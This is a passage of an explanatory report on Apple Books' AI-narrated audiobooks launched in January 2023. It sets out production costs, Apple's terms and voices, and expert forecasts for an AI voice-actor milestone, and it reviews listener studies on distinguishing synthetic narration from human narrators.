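# Apple Books' AI-narrated audiobooks (January 2023) and the test of reading aloud like a voice actor

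## What did Apple launch, and how did it work?

Apple Books digital narration turns an ebook into an audiobook read by a computer-generated voice. Apple announced the service in December 2022, and in January 2023 the public noticed the audiobooks on sale in Apple's online bookstore. It is free for authors. Its first titles were mostly self-published novels, which often have no audio edition because the author cannot afford a narrator.

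AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, has asked them when AI will be able to record a written passage so well that an expert listener cannot distinguish the recording from a voice actor's. Apple's launch is relevant to this question but does not settle it, because a company can sell synthetic readings that fail this test. Listeners' dislike of a reading would not settle it either, since they can dislike one that passes.

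Text-to-speech software, which phone assistants such as Siri use, turns written text into spoken audio. The voice it produces is called a synthetic voice. A voice clone is a synthetic voice built from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. Publishers Weekly's *AI Comes to Audiobooks* (2021) reported that the London company DeepZen had cloned the voice of Edward Herrmann, an actor and audiobook narrator who died in 2014. DeepZen licensed his voice from his estate, built the clone from old recordings and offered it to any customer who would credit him.

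Books require more of text-to-speech than phone assistants do. Kane Simms, a voice-technology specialist, told Publishers Weekly that a single page of a book may need excited, sad, slow and fast voices. A voice that sounds lifelike in a weather report can also become tiresome after an hour.

### What an audiobook costs to make

Narrators usually charge by the finished hour, which is one hour of edited audio ready for sale, however long it took to make. ACX, the Audiobook Creation Exchange, is a marketplace run by Amazon's audiobook company Audible, where authors hire narrators. According to ACX's *Narrate an audiobook*, each finished hour takes about 6.2 hours of work, with two spent recording, three editing and 1.2 listening back for mistakes. The narrator also has to read the book beforehand and look up pronunciations.

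A novel that runs to ten finished hours is about 93,000 words long, at the average pace of 9,300 words an hour that ACX gives, and takes about 62 hours of work to record. The American performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, sets a minimum of $250 per finished hour for work on ACX, according to Backstage's *What Is PFH?*. At that rate the author pays $2,500 for the reading and editing, compared with nothing for Apple's service.

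The $2,500 is the minimum for union work, and it may be slightly high for January 2023, since an older guide, Publishers Weekly's *DIY Self-Publishing Audiobooks*, lists the union minimum as $225 per finished hour. The same guide put the full cost of a ten-hour book, including production, at $3,000 to $4,000 or more. In 2021, Publishers Weekly put the rate for brand-name narrators at $1,000 or more per finished hour, which would come to at least $10,000 for this novel before studio costs.

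Apple competed on price mainly with other synthetic voices, which were cheap but not free. DeepZen charged roughly $160 per finished hour in 2021, or $1,600 for the ten-hour novel, and a rival, Speechki, charged $500 or $1,000 per book depending on the quality of the voice. Boing Boing's *Apple introduces new AI narrated audiobooks* (2023) quoted a column that the journalist Mark Piesing published in the Bookseller, a British trade magazine, in the week of the Apple launch. Piesing put the cost of a standard-length novel at roughly $2,500 with a human reader and $400 with an artificial voice.

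Authors could already get a human reading without paying up front. Jacobi (2013) explained in *Money Talks* that under ACX's royalty share, the narrator takes no fee and the author gives up half of the royalties instead. But the narrator has to risk about 60 hours of work on the book's sales. That risk is a poor one for a novel that sells a few dozen copies a year, which is the sort of book Apple was targeting.

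### From ebook to audiobook

Apple (2022) announced digital narration to publishers on 14 December in a two-sentence notice that few people outside the trade commented on. On 4 January 2023, Leyland Cecco reported in the Guardian that the first titles had gone on sale. Technology sites covered the story within a day, including MacRumors in *AI-Narrated Audiobooks Now Available in Apple Books* (2023).

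The Bookseller's *Apple Books launches new suite of AI narrated audiobooks* summarised what Cecco had learned about the preparations. Apple had planned to launch in mid-November but delayed. It had approached independent publishers, some of them in Canada, as possible partners. Not all agreed, and those who did reportedly had to sign non-disclosure agreements. When The Bookseller searched the store, it found titles such as *Chasing Rainbows* by Mona Ingram and *Dark Water* by Evan Graver. The distributor Ingram told its publishers that Apple had already made "hundreds" of these audiobooks, including nonfiction.

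A book reaches Apple's narration team through an approved partner. The two partners at launch were Draft2Digital, which distributes self-published books, and Ingram CoreSource, which serves publishers. Draft2Digital sends Apple the manuscript and the author's choice of voice, and Apple's team makes the audio.

Apple first decides whether to accept the book. Under Apple's original rules, the ebook had to be in English and already on sale in Apple's store, the person submitting it had to hold the audio rights, and books in the public domain did not qualify. Apple preferred fiction and romance, and refused erotica. It discouraged tables, illustrations and charts, which software can't read aloud well. In later instructions, Apple also asks for few foreign words and phrases, and warns that even a book that meets every condition "may not pass synthesis".

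The author then picks a type of voice, soprano or baritone. Apple chooses the particular voice to suit that preference and the book's content, and nobody can change the choice after submission. The author can supply a square cover or let Apple adapt the ebook's cover.

Production and checking take one to two months. If a recording doesn't meet Apple's standards, Apple notifies the partner and does not publish it. Otherwise, it goes on sale on the date the author chose, or as soon as it is ready if that date has passed. Apple does not take pre-orders.

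A month or two is a long time for a process whose selling point is speed, and MacStories' *Apple Books Begins Offering AI-Based Book Narration* described production as "far from automated". Apple credits linguists, quality control specialists and audio engineers with part of the work. In its instructions to authors, Apple doesn't explain what these people do when the software misreads a line. They might correct a name, generate the sentence again, or reject the book. A finished title may therefore include editors' work as well as the software's, which makes it weaker evidence of what the software can do alone.

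In the store, the audiobook is labeled "Narrated by Apple Books". Its description must also open with a fixed sentence that identifies the reading as "narrated by a digital voice based on a human narrator". Buyers who read the description therefore know that the voice is digital. This is fair to them, but it also makes sales figures weak evidence of whether people can tell the voice from a human one.

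### Who owns the recording

The publisher sets a wholesale price within Apple's limits, and the author earns royalties on sales, minus the partner's commission. In *Every book deserves to be heard*, its main description of the service for authors, Apple also promises that the author or publisher "retains audiobook rights".

Authors keep the right to make other recordings, so they can still hire a narrator and sell that version anywhere, but they do not own the recording Apple made. Under Draft2Digital's *Audiobook Terms of Service*, the author has "no right, title, or interest" in it beyond the rights in the underlying book. PublishDrive, a distributor that later became a partner, says in *New Feature Available* that Apple owns the audiobook outright, including the copyright.

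Apple is also the recording's only distributor, apart from libraries, so the author cannot take the file to another shop. An author who wants to end the agreement for a title normally has to wait until at least six months after the audiobook first goes on sale. These terms may be reasonable for someone who would otherwise have no audiobook.

### The voices

The first two voices were Madison, a soprano, and Jackson, a baritone, both for fiction and romance. Smithsonian Magazine's *You Can Listen to Audiobooks Narrated by Artificial Intelligence* reported that two more, Helena and Mitchell, would follow for nonfiction and self-development. Apple matches its voices to genres, on the reasonable assumption that romance and self-development books need different narrators.

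Apple has since opened the service to mysteries and thrillers and to science fiction and fantasy, with narration by the Madison voice and a new baritone, Warren, according to Bookwire's *The easiest way to create audiobooks with Apple*. Nonfiction and self-development are now open to submissions as well. Bookwire, a digital book distributor, is one of the later partners, as is PublishDrive.

Apple added a British voice, Amberley, in August 2024. It is a soprano with no baritone counterpart and is not available for nonfiction, according to PublishDrive's *Apple Books Expands Digital Narration with New British Voice*. For PublishDrive's customers, the ebook's language setting determines the voice. PublishDrive's *Apple Books Digital Narration* explains that they get Amberley if the setting is "English (United Kingdom)" and Madison if it is "English". Apple's later instructions still require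 the book to be in English.

Apple has told authors very little about how it made any of these voices. It mentions "advanced speech synthesis technology", the specialists who work on the recordings, and cooperation with "publishers, authors, and narrators". The compulsory notice states that each voice is based on a human narrator. Apple's pages for authors and partners do not name those narrators or describe the type of model, the recordings used to make it, or any test in which listeners compared the voices with human ones.

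This makes it hard to say whether Madison is a voice clone. A voice "based on a human narrator" could be a close copy of one woman's voice under an invented name, which is how DeepZen sold most of its voices in 2021, or it could sound very different from hers. Only Apple and the narrator would know. Narrators and Apple were soon in dispute over whose recordings Apple had used to train its software.

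### What was already on sale in January 2023

Synthetic voices had been reading books for years by then. Amazon's Kindle could read ebooks aloud, according to Literary Hub's *Why AI Narrators Will Never Be Able to Tell a Real Human Story*, but this was a feature of the device and wasn't sold as an audiobook. By late 2021, several start-ups were making complete audiobooks for publishers. One of them, Speechki, had processed more than a thousand, mostly in Swedish and Russian.

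In November 2021, Publishers Weekly counted some 50 retailers and library suppliers that accepted AI-narrated audiobooks, including Apple Books. A year later, Apple began making the recordings itself.

Google was the first large technology company to offer auto-narrated audiobooks. It announced them in December 2020 as a test with American and British publishers, as Li (2020) reported in *Google wants to offer audio versions of more books using auto-generated narrators*. While the publishers' tool was still in testing, Google gave away twenty machine-read public-domain books, eight of them fiction, according to 9to5Google. In 2022 it opened the tool to publishers in six countries.

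Google's offer was more generous in some respects. According to Publishers Weekly's *Google Play Books Expands AI Audiobook Narration*, publishers could choose among more than 35 voices in English or Spanish and correct the pronunciation themselves. They kept 52% of the revenue, and Google charged nothing during the trial period. Google also let them download the finished audiobook and sell it through other shops, which Apple does not allow. Less than two weeks after the Guardian's story, Somers (2023) reported in *Audio* that Google and Bookwire would offer auto-narration in five languages, including German, French and Brazilian Portuguese.

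Audible, the largest seller, required a human narrator for audiobooks submitted through ACX and banned text-to-speech recordings, saying that its customers choose an audiobook for the performance as well as the story. ACX's rules have since allowed for exceptions. The ban mattered because Audible controlled as much as half of the market for some kinds of book. Apple's store was small by comparison. MIDiA Research's *How AI narration could transform Apple Books' creator economy* found that 11% of consumers listened to audiobooks every month, and that only 6% of those listeners regularly used Apple Books.

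Apple was therefore not the first company to sell AI narration or to offer it free, but its choice of books was bolder. It started with fiction and romance, where the narrator has to play the characters as well as pronounce the words. In 2021, Publishers Weekly had found general agreement that the technology worked best on narrative nonfiction, which has a steady rhythm, although DeepZen and another start-up, Scribe Audio, were already trying novels.

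## What does the voice-actor milestone require, and did Apple's voices meet it?

AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the voice-actor milestone in 2016, 2022 and 2023, as part of a long list of tasks that included folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a bestselling novel. It invited people who had recently published machine learning research at leading conferences, and did not select them for knowledge of speech or acting.

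The milestone in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* requires software to turn a written passage into audio that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener". That wording has stayed the same.

### The passage, the actor and the listener

AI Impacts set no length for the passage, so a single paragraph would qualify. A paragraph is much easier than a book because the software has fewer chances to make mistakes and the listener has less time to notice that every sentence ends on the same note. Apple's voices had to narrate whole novels, and a voice that passed on a paragraph could still be recognizably synthetic by the end of the first chapter.

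It also isn't clear who picks the passage. A lab would probably choose a calm description, while a sceptical tester would choose something harder, such as a quarrel in which one character is lying. AI Impacts defined the scope of some other tasks more carefully. The Lego task covers "any LEGO set", and the translation task covers "most types of text". The reading task has no such phrase, so on a literal reading one good passage might be enough, though most people would probably want more before calling the problem solved.

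The software has to match a professional voice actor, but not any particular one, so it can pass in a voice that nobody has heard before. Another item on the list does involve a specific artist, requiring a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by, for example, Taylor Swift. The reading doesn't have to be good either, since some professional narration is dull and software that matched it would pass.

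An expert listener should be harder to fool than the average audiobook buyer, though AI Impacts did not define expertise. A speech engineer would listen for faint distortions. A director who works with narrators would notice stress on the wrong word, which suggests that the reader has not understood the sentence. A recording might fool one and not the other, so a cautious interpretation of the milestone requires it to fool both.

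In practice, "can't be distinguished" has to mean that the expert does no better than guessing. Suppose an expert hears 20 recordings, and a coin toss decides whether each is an actor's or the software's. Someone who guesses will get about 10 right on average, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A score of 15 would therefore be strong evidence that the expert can hear a difference.

A score of 11 would be much weaker evidence. An expert who can hear some difference and is right 60% of the time in the long run would score 15 or more in only about one test in eight, so a short test can easily make a voice seem better than it is.

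### Feasible, as opposed to on sale

AI Impacts asked when the task would be feasible, which may be long before anyone does it. Its *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the definition that respondents saw just above the list of tasks. A task is feasible if at least one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in under a year if it chose to. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

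This sensibly keeps business decisions out of the forecast, since AI researchers have no special insight into what companies will decide to sell. It also makes the forecast hard to check. A published recording that passes a fair test shows that a lab has reached the milestone, probably some months earlier, but labs busy with other work may have reached it without publishing a recording.

### What researchers predicted

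In 2016, researchers expected the task to become feasible in about 2025 or 2026. The later surveys did not change the picture much.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of the milestone by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352, of whom 43 answered on reading aloud | 2025 (combined forecast) or 2026 (median answer) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2027 (median answer) |
| 2023 | 2,778, of whom about 250 answered on reading aloud | 2033 at the latest (combined forecast) |

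The two dates for 2016 come from the same survey. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of reaching the milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%. Their median answers were 5, 10 and 15 years. It asked the other half for the chance after 10, 20 and 50 years, and their median answers were 50%, 90% and 99%. The median answers from both halves therefore gave a 50% chance by 2026.

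In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues arrived at nine years by a different calculation. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers to show how the chance grows year by year. Then they averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

Unlike a median, this average depends on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If three researchers expect an even chance after 4, 10 and 12 years, their median is 10 years. But they might put the chance within nine years at 90%, 40% and 20%, which averages 50%, so their combined forecast would be 9 years. With only 43 respondents, the one-year gap between the two methods means very little.

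Neither date deserves much weight. Six other tasks in the 2016 survey had the same medians of 5, 10 and 15 years, including assembling Lego, beating professional testers at Atari games and learning to translate a language from subtitled films. These tasks are unlikely to all be equally hard. Many respondents had probably never thought about the task and wrote down round numbers.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* has the same problem, because it closed in early August, four months before Apple announced digital narration. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the survey's median date for reading aloud as 2027. That is only one year later than the 2016 survey's median, whereas the typical task slipped by three years, so the forecast looks fairly stable.

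But half of the 32 tasks had a forecast date of 2027. One of them was playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, which Alexander counts as achieved in 2019. He wonders whether respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but solvable problem, whatever year they are asked. If so, the 2027 date shows little more than that researchers thought reading aloud was hard but solvable.

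The third survey took place in October 2023, nine months after Apple's audiobooks went on sale (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. Reading aloud is not among them, so respondents expected it by 2033.

The actual forecast was probably some years earlier than that. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ranked 32 tasks by how much earlier their forecast dates had moved since 2022. Dates moved earlier for 21 of the tasks, and reading aloud is near the end of that group, so its date moved slightly earlier.

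These researchers' answers are weak evidence about what any lab could do in October 2023, and they don't show that the researchers had heard Apple's voices and judged them inadequate. AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks on the list, whether or not AI could already do them, and the poker example shows that respondents will give a future date to something that has already happened.

### The gradings of 2023

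Two 2023 reviews of the 2016 forecasts marked the voice-actor milestone as not reached. The first came out in February, a month after Apple's titles went on sale, and Alexander's came out later that year.

This is consistent with the 2016 forecasts. The medians gave the milestone a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026, and a straight line between those points gives a little over 20% by early 2023. The researchers therefore expected that it would still be unmet then, though not with great confidence.

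The feasibility clause is hard to grade because graders can only see what labs have made public. The February reviewer counted a task as feasible only if someone had publicly shown AI doing it, and accepted that labs might have achieved more in private. Alexander describes his own grading as "hard and subjective". The two verdicts are good evidence that no lab had publicly met the milestone by then, but weaker evidence that no lab could have.

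Both reviews also shortened the task to a label that changes its meaning. Alexander's label, a recording "indistinguishable from a human", describes an easier task because it leaves out the voice actor and the expert. Any voice that fails the easier task must also fail the full one, so his verdict still holds if he graded by the label.

The February label was reading aloud "better than humans", which is a different task from the milestone's. Software can read aloud better than most people, since it never stumbles or runs out of breath, and still be instantly recognisable as software. It could also match a voice actor perfectly without being better than one, so a voice that failed the test in the label might still meet the milestone. The label was probably shorthand, though, since the reviewer had the full wording.

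AI Impacts also labels the task loosely in its charts, as "Read text aloud", which a Kindle could do years before Apple's launch.

More recent evidence comes from a forecast rather than a grading. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast future events. In June 2026, forecasters gave a 77% chance that AI would produce "indistinguishable voice actor recordings" by 2028. The question was still open, possibly only because nobody had run a test that would settle it.

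### Apple's voices in January 2023

Apple put samples of its voices online, so anyone could judge them without buying a book. 9to5Mac's *Apple Books launches AI-narrated audiobooks initiative* said listeners could "probably still tell" that software had generated the audio. It also called the voices "very convincing" and of higher fidelity than Siri's voice. Siri has to answer at once, while Apple had a month or more to prepare each audiobook, so some improvement was to be expected.

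The conditions favored Apple, which had chosen the samples itself, presumably from its better ones. They were also much shorter than a book. The reviewer covers Apple products for a living and was not judging as an expert in narration. If he could hear that the voice was synthetic, a director or a speech engineer very likely could too.

However, the reviewer knew the voice was synthetic, and people who know this may notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, or imagine flaws that aren't there. A blind test, in which listeners don't know which recordings are human, would remove this problem and provide stronger evidence than a single reviewer's "probably", but Apple hasn't described one.

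Apple's voices almost certainly did not meet the milestone. It requires a recording that an expert who is trying to tell the difference can't distinguish from a human voice actor's, and Apple's voices probably didn't fool a technology reporter.

Apple's launch is much weaker evidence about whether the milestone was feasible in January 2023 than about whether Apple's own voices met it. Apple wanted to produce large numbers of audiobooks cheaply, not to fool experts, and it told every buyer that the narrator was a digital voice. A lab aiming for the milestone could have worked for a year on one voice and a few pages of text. It could also have generated a hundred versions of each sentence and kept the best, although some people would object that choosing the best is a director's job and that the software should do it unaided.

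Apple's voices may not have been its best effort, only the best it could afford to run on a free service. Apple is one of the richest companies in the world and had specialists checking each book, so the fact that the voices were still recognisable is some evidence that nobody could have done better, but it isn't conclusive.

The timing also counts against it. Apple had planned to launch in mid-November 2022, so it must have built the voices by then, and possibly long before. A task was feasible in January 2023 if a leading lab could have completed it by January 2024. Speech synthesis could have improved a good deal in the more than a year between those two points, Apple's planned launch and January 2024. If any lab's recordings passed a fair test during 2023, the milestone was already feasible when Apple's audiobooks went on sale, however synthetic Madison and Jackson sounded.

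## Can listeners tell a synthetic narrator from a human one?

People who hear one short clip often can't tell a good voice clone from a human speaker. In the best recent test that let listeners compare the two directly, they picked the human about four times out of five. These results don't measure whether listeners would enjoy or pay for a whole book in a synthetic voice.

### Rating single sentences

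Researchers have traditionally tested synthetic speech by asking people how natural it sounds. Listeners rate short recordings, usually from 1 to 5, and the average of their ratings is called the mean opinion score.

In December 2017, listeners rated Google's Tacotron 2 almost as highly as a human speaker. In *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) trained it on 24.6 hours of recordings of one professional speaker, then had it read 100 new sentences. At least eight people rated each one. Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 and the speaker's own recordings scored 4.58, a gap smaller than the margin of error.

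But the raters judged each recording separately, and two recordings can earn the same score while sounding obviously different. When raters compared the two versions of each sentence directly, they preferred the human by 0.27 points on a scale from -3 to 3. In their comments, they mostly blamed occasional mispronunciations. In another set of 100 sentences, Shen and colleagues counted 23 with unnatural prosody (the rhythm, stress and pitch of speech), such as emphasis on the wrong word.

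Listeners can rate speech highly even when they can often tell it is synthetic. *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested XTTS, a freely available voice-cloning model. Listeners rated its quality 77 out of 100, compared with 75 for the human recordings. But they judged only 42% of XTTS's clips to be human, against 71% of the human ones.

### From a sentence to a chapter

A synthetic voice that matches a human on single sentences may still fall short over a chapter, because a sentence can sound natural on its own but be wrong for its place in the story. A narrator has to vary the pace to suit the story and give each character a voice that listeners will still recognize fifty pages later.

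In *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Clark, Silen and colleagues (2019) played listeners 103 paragraphs of news, both whole and as separate sentences. The human recordings scored slightly higher as whole paragraphs, while the synthetic ones scored lower, even though the paragraphs averaged only three sentences. The researchers suggest that listeners may rate a clip largely by its worst moment, which would lower the scores of longer clips. Their software also read each sentence without any information about the previous one.

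Newer systems use the surrounding text. In *Audiobook-CC* (2025), a system that combines this context with instructions for the dialogue scored 4.25 on whole chapters, compared with 3.88 for the better of two rival programs. These scores show progress over other software, but not how close the system is to a human narrator. In *S-VoCAL* (2026), Berthe-Pardo and Michel consider synthetic narration more natural than ever but see larger gaps in how it plays characters and conveys complex emotion.

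These gaps could matter commercially. In *Audio-Based Understanding of Audiobook Narration Appeal*, Elisha, Beguerisse-Díaz and Benetos (2026) studied 8,854 audiobooks from LibriVox, where volunteers read public-domain books. Page views per day varied nearly as much between recordings of the same book as between different books. Page views are a crude measure of appeal, and volunteers probably differ in skill more than professionals do, but the choice of narrator seems to matter a good deal.

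### Judging one clip at a time

In the Queen Mary University of London study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked 50 listeners directly whether voices were human. The listeners heard 40 human voices and 40 clones of the same speakers, in clips of one sentence each. The researchers made the clones with software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, using about four minutes of recordings per speaker.

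Listeners judged the clones human 58% of the time and the real speakers 62% of the time. These percentages depend partly on how willing people are to answer "human", whatever they hear. Psychologists remove that effect with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"). They convert each percentage into a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, and subtract:

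d′ = z(0.62) − z(0.58) ≈ 0.31 − 0.20 ≈ 0.1

A d′ of 0 means listeners can't tell the voices apart. With a d′ of 0.1, a listener who heard a clone and a real speaker side by side should pick the real one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Generic voices, which ElevenLabs can generate from a gender, an age and an accent without copying a particular person, were much easier to spot than clones. Another 50 listeners judged 41% of the generic voices human, compared with 81% of the real speakers. These figures give a d′ of about 1.1, which means that a listener who heard a generic voice and a real one side by side would pick the human nearly 80% of the time. Lavan and colleagues calculated d′ for each listener and then averaged the results, which gave 1.30 for the generic voices and 0.10 for the clones.

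Both groups heard the same human recordings, but listeners judged 81% of them human when they were mixed with generic voices and 62% when they were mixed with clones. People evidently judge a voice partly by the others they have just heard. A claim that listeners took a synthetic voice for human 58% of the time therefore means little without the figure for real voices in the same test. When Lavan and colleagues put all three kinds of voice into one experiment, listeners judged 72% of the real speakers, 70% of the clones and only 39% of the generic voices to be human.

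Lavan and colleagues gave the clones some help by regenerating clips that had obvious flaws and removing the breaths from every recording, including the human ones. The real speakers came from a speech database and had an average age of 23, so they don't represent experienced narrators well.

Varadhan and colleagues used professional voice actors speaking in a conversational style. Listeners judged the actors human 71% of the time, and clones by the companies PlayHT and ElevenLabs 71% and 70% of the time. For freely available models, the figure ranged from 31% to 50%. The experiment used only two of the actors' voices, and the listeners were members of the public.

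One test of voice clones found a less close match. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners correctly identified about 60% of the AI voices and mistook the other 40% for human. According to Lavan and colleagues, they judged 67% of the real voices human. These rates give a d′ of about 0.7, which is poor detection but well above guessing.

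Two industry surveys from 2026 used longer or more commercial material. Edison Research, a polling company, played excerpts from a science fiction thriller to more than 1,000 American fiction audiobook listeners (Edison Research's *In largest study of its kind U.S. fiction audiobook consumers rate Spoken*). Half heard a professional narrator and half heard an AI version with a different voice for each character. Spoken, which makes the AI version, commissioned the survey (Edison Research's *AI vs human audiobook narration*). Crowd React Media played a station promotion and a Mother's Day reminder to 1,326 radio listeners, half of whom heard a professional voice actor and half AI (Radio Ink's *Study*).

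| Test | Synthetic voices judged human | Real voices judged human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 58% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 41% | 81% | 1.1 |
| Varadhan and colleagues, ElevenLabs clones | 70% | 71% | 0.0 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 40% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Edison Research, audiobook excerpts | 61% | 65% | 0.1 |
| Crowd React Media, radio clips | 55% | 59% | 0.1 |

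The last two rows are rougher comparisons than the others because each listener heard only the human or only the AI version. Each survey also used a single human performer, so a different narrator could have changed the result.

### Hearing both versions

Comparing two readings of the same words should make any difference easier to hear. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of trained actors improvising as customer-service staff with six commercial systems speaking the same lines. Listeners heard an actor and a system one after the other, over a simulated phone line, and about half of them had to say which sounded more like a real person. That half chose the system 19% of the time; guessing would have given about 50%.

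Listeners chose the actor in 81% of trials, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2. That figure already allows for the advantage of hearing both versions, so something else must explain the contrast with the clones in the Queen Mary study. One possible explanation is that the systems used stock voices rather than clones of the actors. Another is that the actors were improvising in a conversation, while the software had only a transcript of each line. Audiobook narrators, like the software, read from a text, so they should be easier for software to match in this respect.

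Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested clones of people speaking in meetings. Three listeners heard each real recording next to its clone, and even the most convincing system, a version of Qwen3-TTS, passed as the real one in only 36% of rounds. Some of the clues, such as missing background noise, would be irrelevant to an audiobook. But the clones also usually kept a steady pace where people speed up and slow down, and two listeners found them emotionally flatter in acted dialogue, both of which would matter a great deal in a novel.

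An informal test by Storytel, a Swedish audiobook streaming service, is harder to interpret. Storytel says nine out of ten people it tested on the streets of Stockholm could not tell which narration was human. With two recordings to choose from, about half should have guessed correctly by chance. Storytel may have played more than two recordings, or counted people who said they weren't sure among those who couldn't tell.

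### Do listeners mind?

People can recognize a synthetic voice and still be happy to listen to it. Girard and colleagues asked the rest of their listeners which speaker they would rather talk to, and the software's share rose from 19% to 36%. The most popular system, Cartesia, reached 49%, level with the actors. By contrast, the Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?* reports that 75 listeners often mistook synthetic voices for human ones but found them less attractive on average.

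The best evidence on audiobooks comes from the University of Vienna. *AI Voices and The Audiobook* (Ahrens-Schwabe and Kosch, 2025) describes an experiment in which 500 audiobook listeners each rated four one-minute excerpts. Some heard professional recordings and others heard ElevenLabs versions of the same passages. *Who cares about artificial intelligence?* (Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences in ratings as "minute". Telling listeners that the narrator was artificial did not change the comparison, and neither did including dialogue, which one might expect software to struggle with. However, each participant heard only four minutes of narration, a small part of a ten-hour book.

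In Edison Research's survey, the AI version did better on passages with several characters. Its overall favorability was 61%, compared with 53% for the human narrator, and it led on quality of narration (66% to 60%) and engagement (58% to 49%). But the AI version used a cast of voices, while the human narrator read alone. On exposition without several characters, where a cast has little to add, listeners rated the human higher. The AI version's lead may therefore come from the casting, and a full human cast might have beaten both. Spoken also has a stake in the result, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the survey with more than one book.

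Crowd React Media surveyed listeners before and after telling them whether the voice in a radio clip was human or AI. Beforehand, the two versions of the first clip were almost equally appealing, at 60% for the human and 61% for the AI. Afterwards, 48% of those who had heard the human said they felt more favorable toward the clip and 4% less, compared with 25% and 20% of those who had heard the AI. Most of the AI group didn't change their minds, but some were angry, including one who felt that the station was "lying to listeners".

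A label can affect how listeners rate a voice, even when the label is false. In *The label effect in speech perception*, Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues played 200 people short excerpts from novels, some with the wrong label. Listeners preferred human voices overall, but rated AI voices labeled "human" above human voices labeled "AI-generated".

The two experiments made different comparisons, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Vienna one. The Vienna researchers compared an AI label with no label, while Kipp and colleagues compared it with a "human" label. The radio survey suggests that much of the effect is a bonus for the human performer. If so, a notice like Apple's, identifying the narrator as a digital voice, may hurt an audiobook less than a prominent human credit would help it.

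### Would they pay?

Listeners are less receptive to AI narration when surveys ask about it in the abstract. The American Audio Publishers Association found that the share of listeners willing to try it fell from 70% in 2025 to 61% in 2026, according to PPC Land's *Audiobook sales hit $2.43 billion in 2025*. Edison Research also ran the 2026 survey, questioning 1,706 adults who listen to spoken-word audio (Shelf Awareness' *APA* (2026)). Synthetic voices were improving over this period, so better technology does not automatically make people more willing to try AI narration.

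Being willing to try an AI audiobook is an easy standard to meet, but at the start of the Spoken survey, only 31% of listeners thought they were likely to listen to one. After hearing an excerpt, 65% said they would be likely to listen to one made with Spoken's system. Many had probably expected something worse. But the second question was also about a particular product they had just sampled, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

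The survey also asked listeners about buying, after they had learned which version was AI. Purchase intent was 46% for the AI narration and 49% for the human one, which Spoken's announcement calls "statistically comparable". RAIN News, a trade publication, was prepared to "raise an eyebrow at that". The description is fair but easy to misread as a claim that the two are equal, which the survey was too small to show. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly six points, so the true figure could be anything from a nine-point lead for the human to a three-point lead for the AI.

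People also say they will buy many things that they never buy. Records of what they choose would be better evidence. Storytel lets users switch between a book's human narrator, a clone of a star Swedish narrator and several generic AI voices, and Berglund and Hedman-Dybeck (2025, *Machines telling stories*) are combining logs of these choices with surveys of the same users. This will show what subscribers prefer when switching is free, but not what they would pay for.

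### A test that would match the milestone

None of these experiments tests the voice-actor milestone, mainly because none used expert listeners. A suitable test would have professional narrators and software read the same passages, each several minutes long and with some dialogue. Someone independent of the lab would choose the passages, preferably from unpublished books, so the software could not have learned from an existing recording. The organizers would match the volume and sound quality, play each pair in random order, and ask audiobook directors and speech engineers which reading was human. They would also decide in advance whether the lab may regenerate bad sentences, as Lavan and colleagues did.

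For experts who are only guessing, the 95% margin of error around 50% over *n* independent trials is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

The margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 100 trials and 5 points for 400. Experts who scored 50% over 100 trials could still be right 59% of the time in the long run, which would be a real ability to hear the difference. The same score over 400 trials would rule out a long-run accuracy much above 55%. No number of trials can prove that the experts have no ability, so the organizers would have to decide beforehand how small an ability to ignore.

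In practice, the margins would be wider, because each expert would judge many pairs. *TontaubeV1* (2026) reports a blind test in which 40 listeners compared two speech programs reading passages from books and preferred one program in 281 of 400 pairs, or 70%. If all 400 choices had been independent, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points. The published interval is wider, from 64.2% to 75.7%, or nearly 6 points either way, presumably because ten answers from one person are less informative than single answers from ten people.

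With five-minute readings, 400 pairs would take 67 hours of listening, or more than three hours for each member of a panel of 20. Half-hour chapters would take 400 hours. A large AI company can afford this but most university researchers can't, which may be one reason they usually test sentences and short excerpts.

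## How did narrators respond, and how far has AI narration spread?

Many narrators and some authors objected to Apple's launch. The objections grew a month later, when narrators learned that a distributor's contract let Apple train software on their recordings. Amazon, Google and Spotify now sell AI narration in some form, but there is still very little evidence of how much work narrators have lost to it.

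### The case for and against in January 2023

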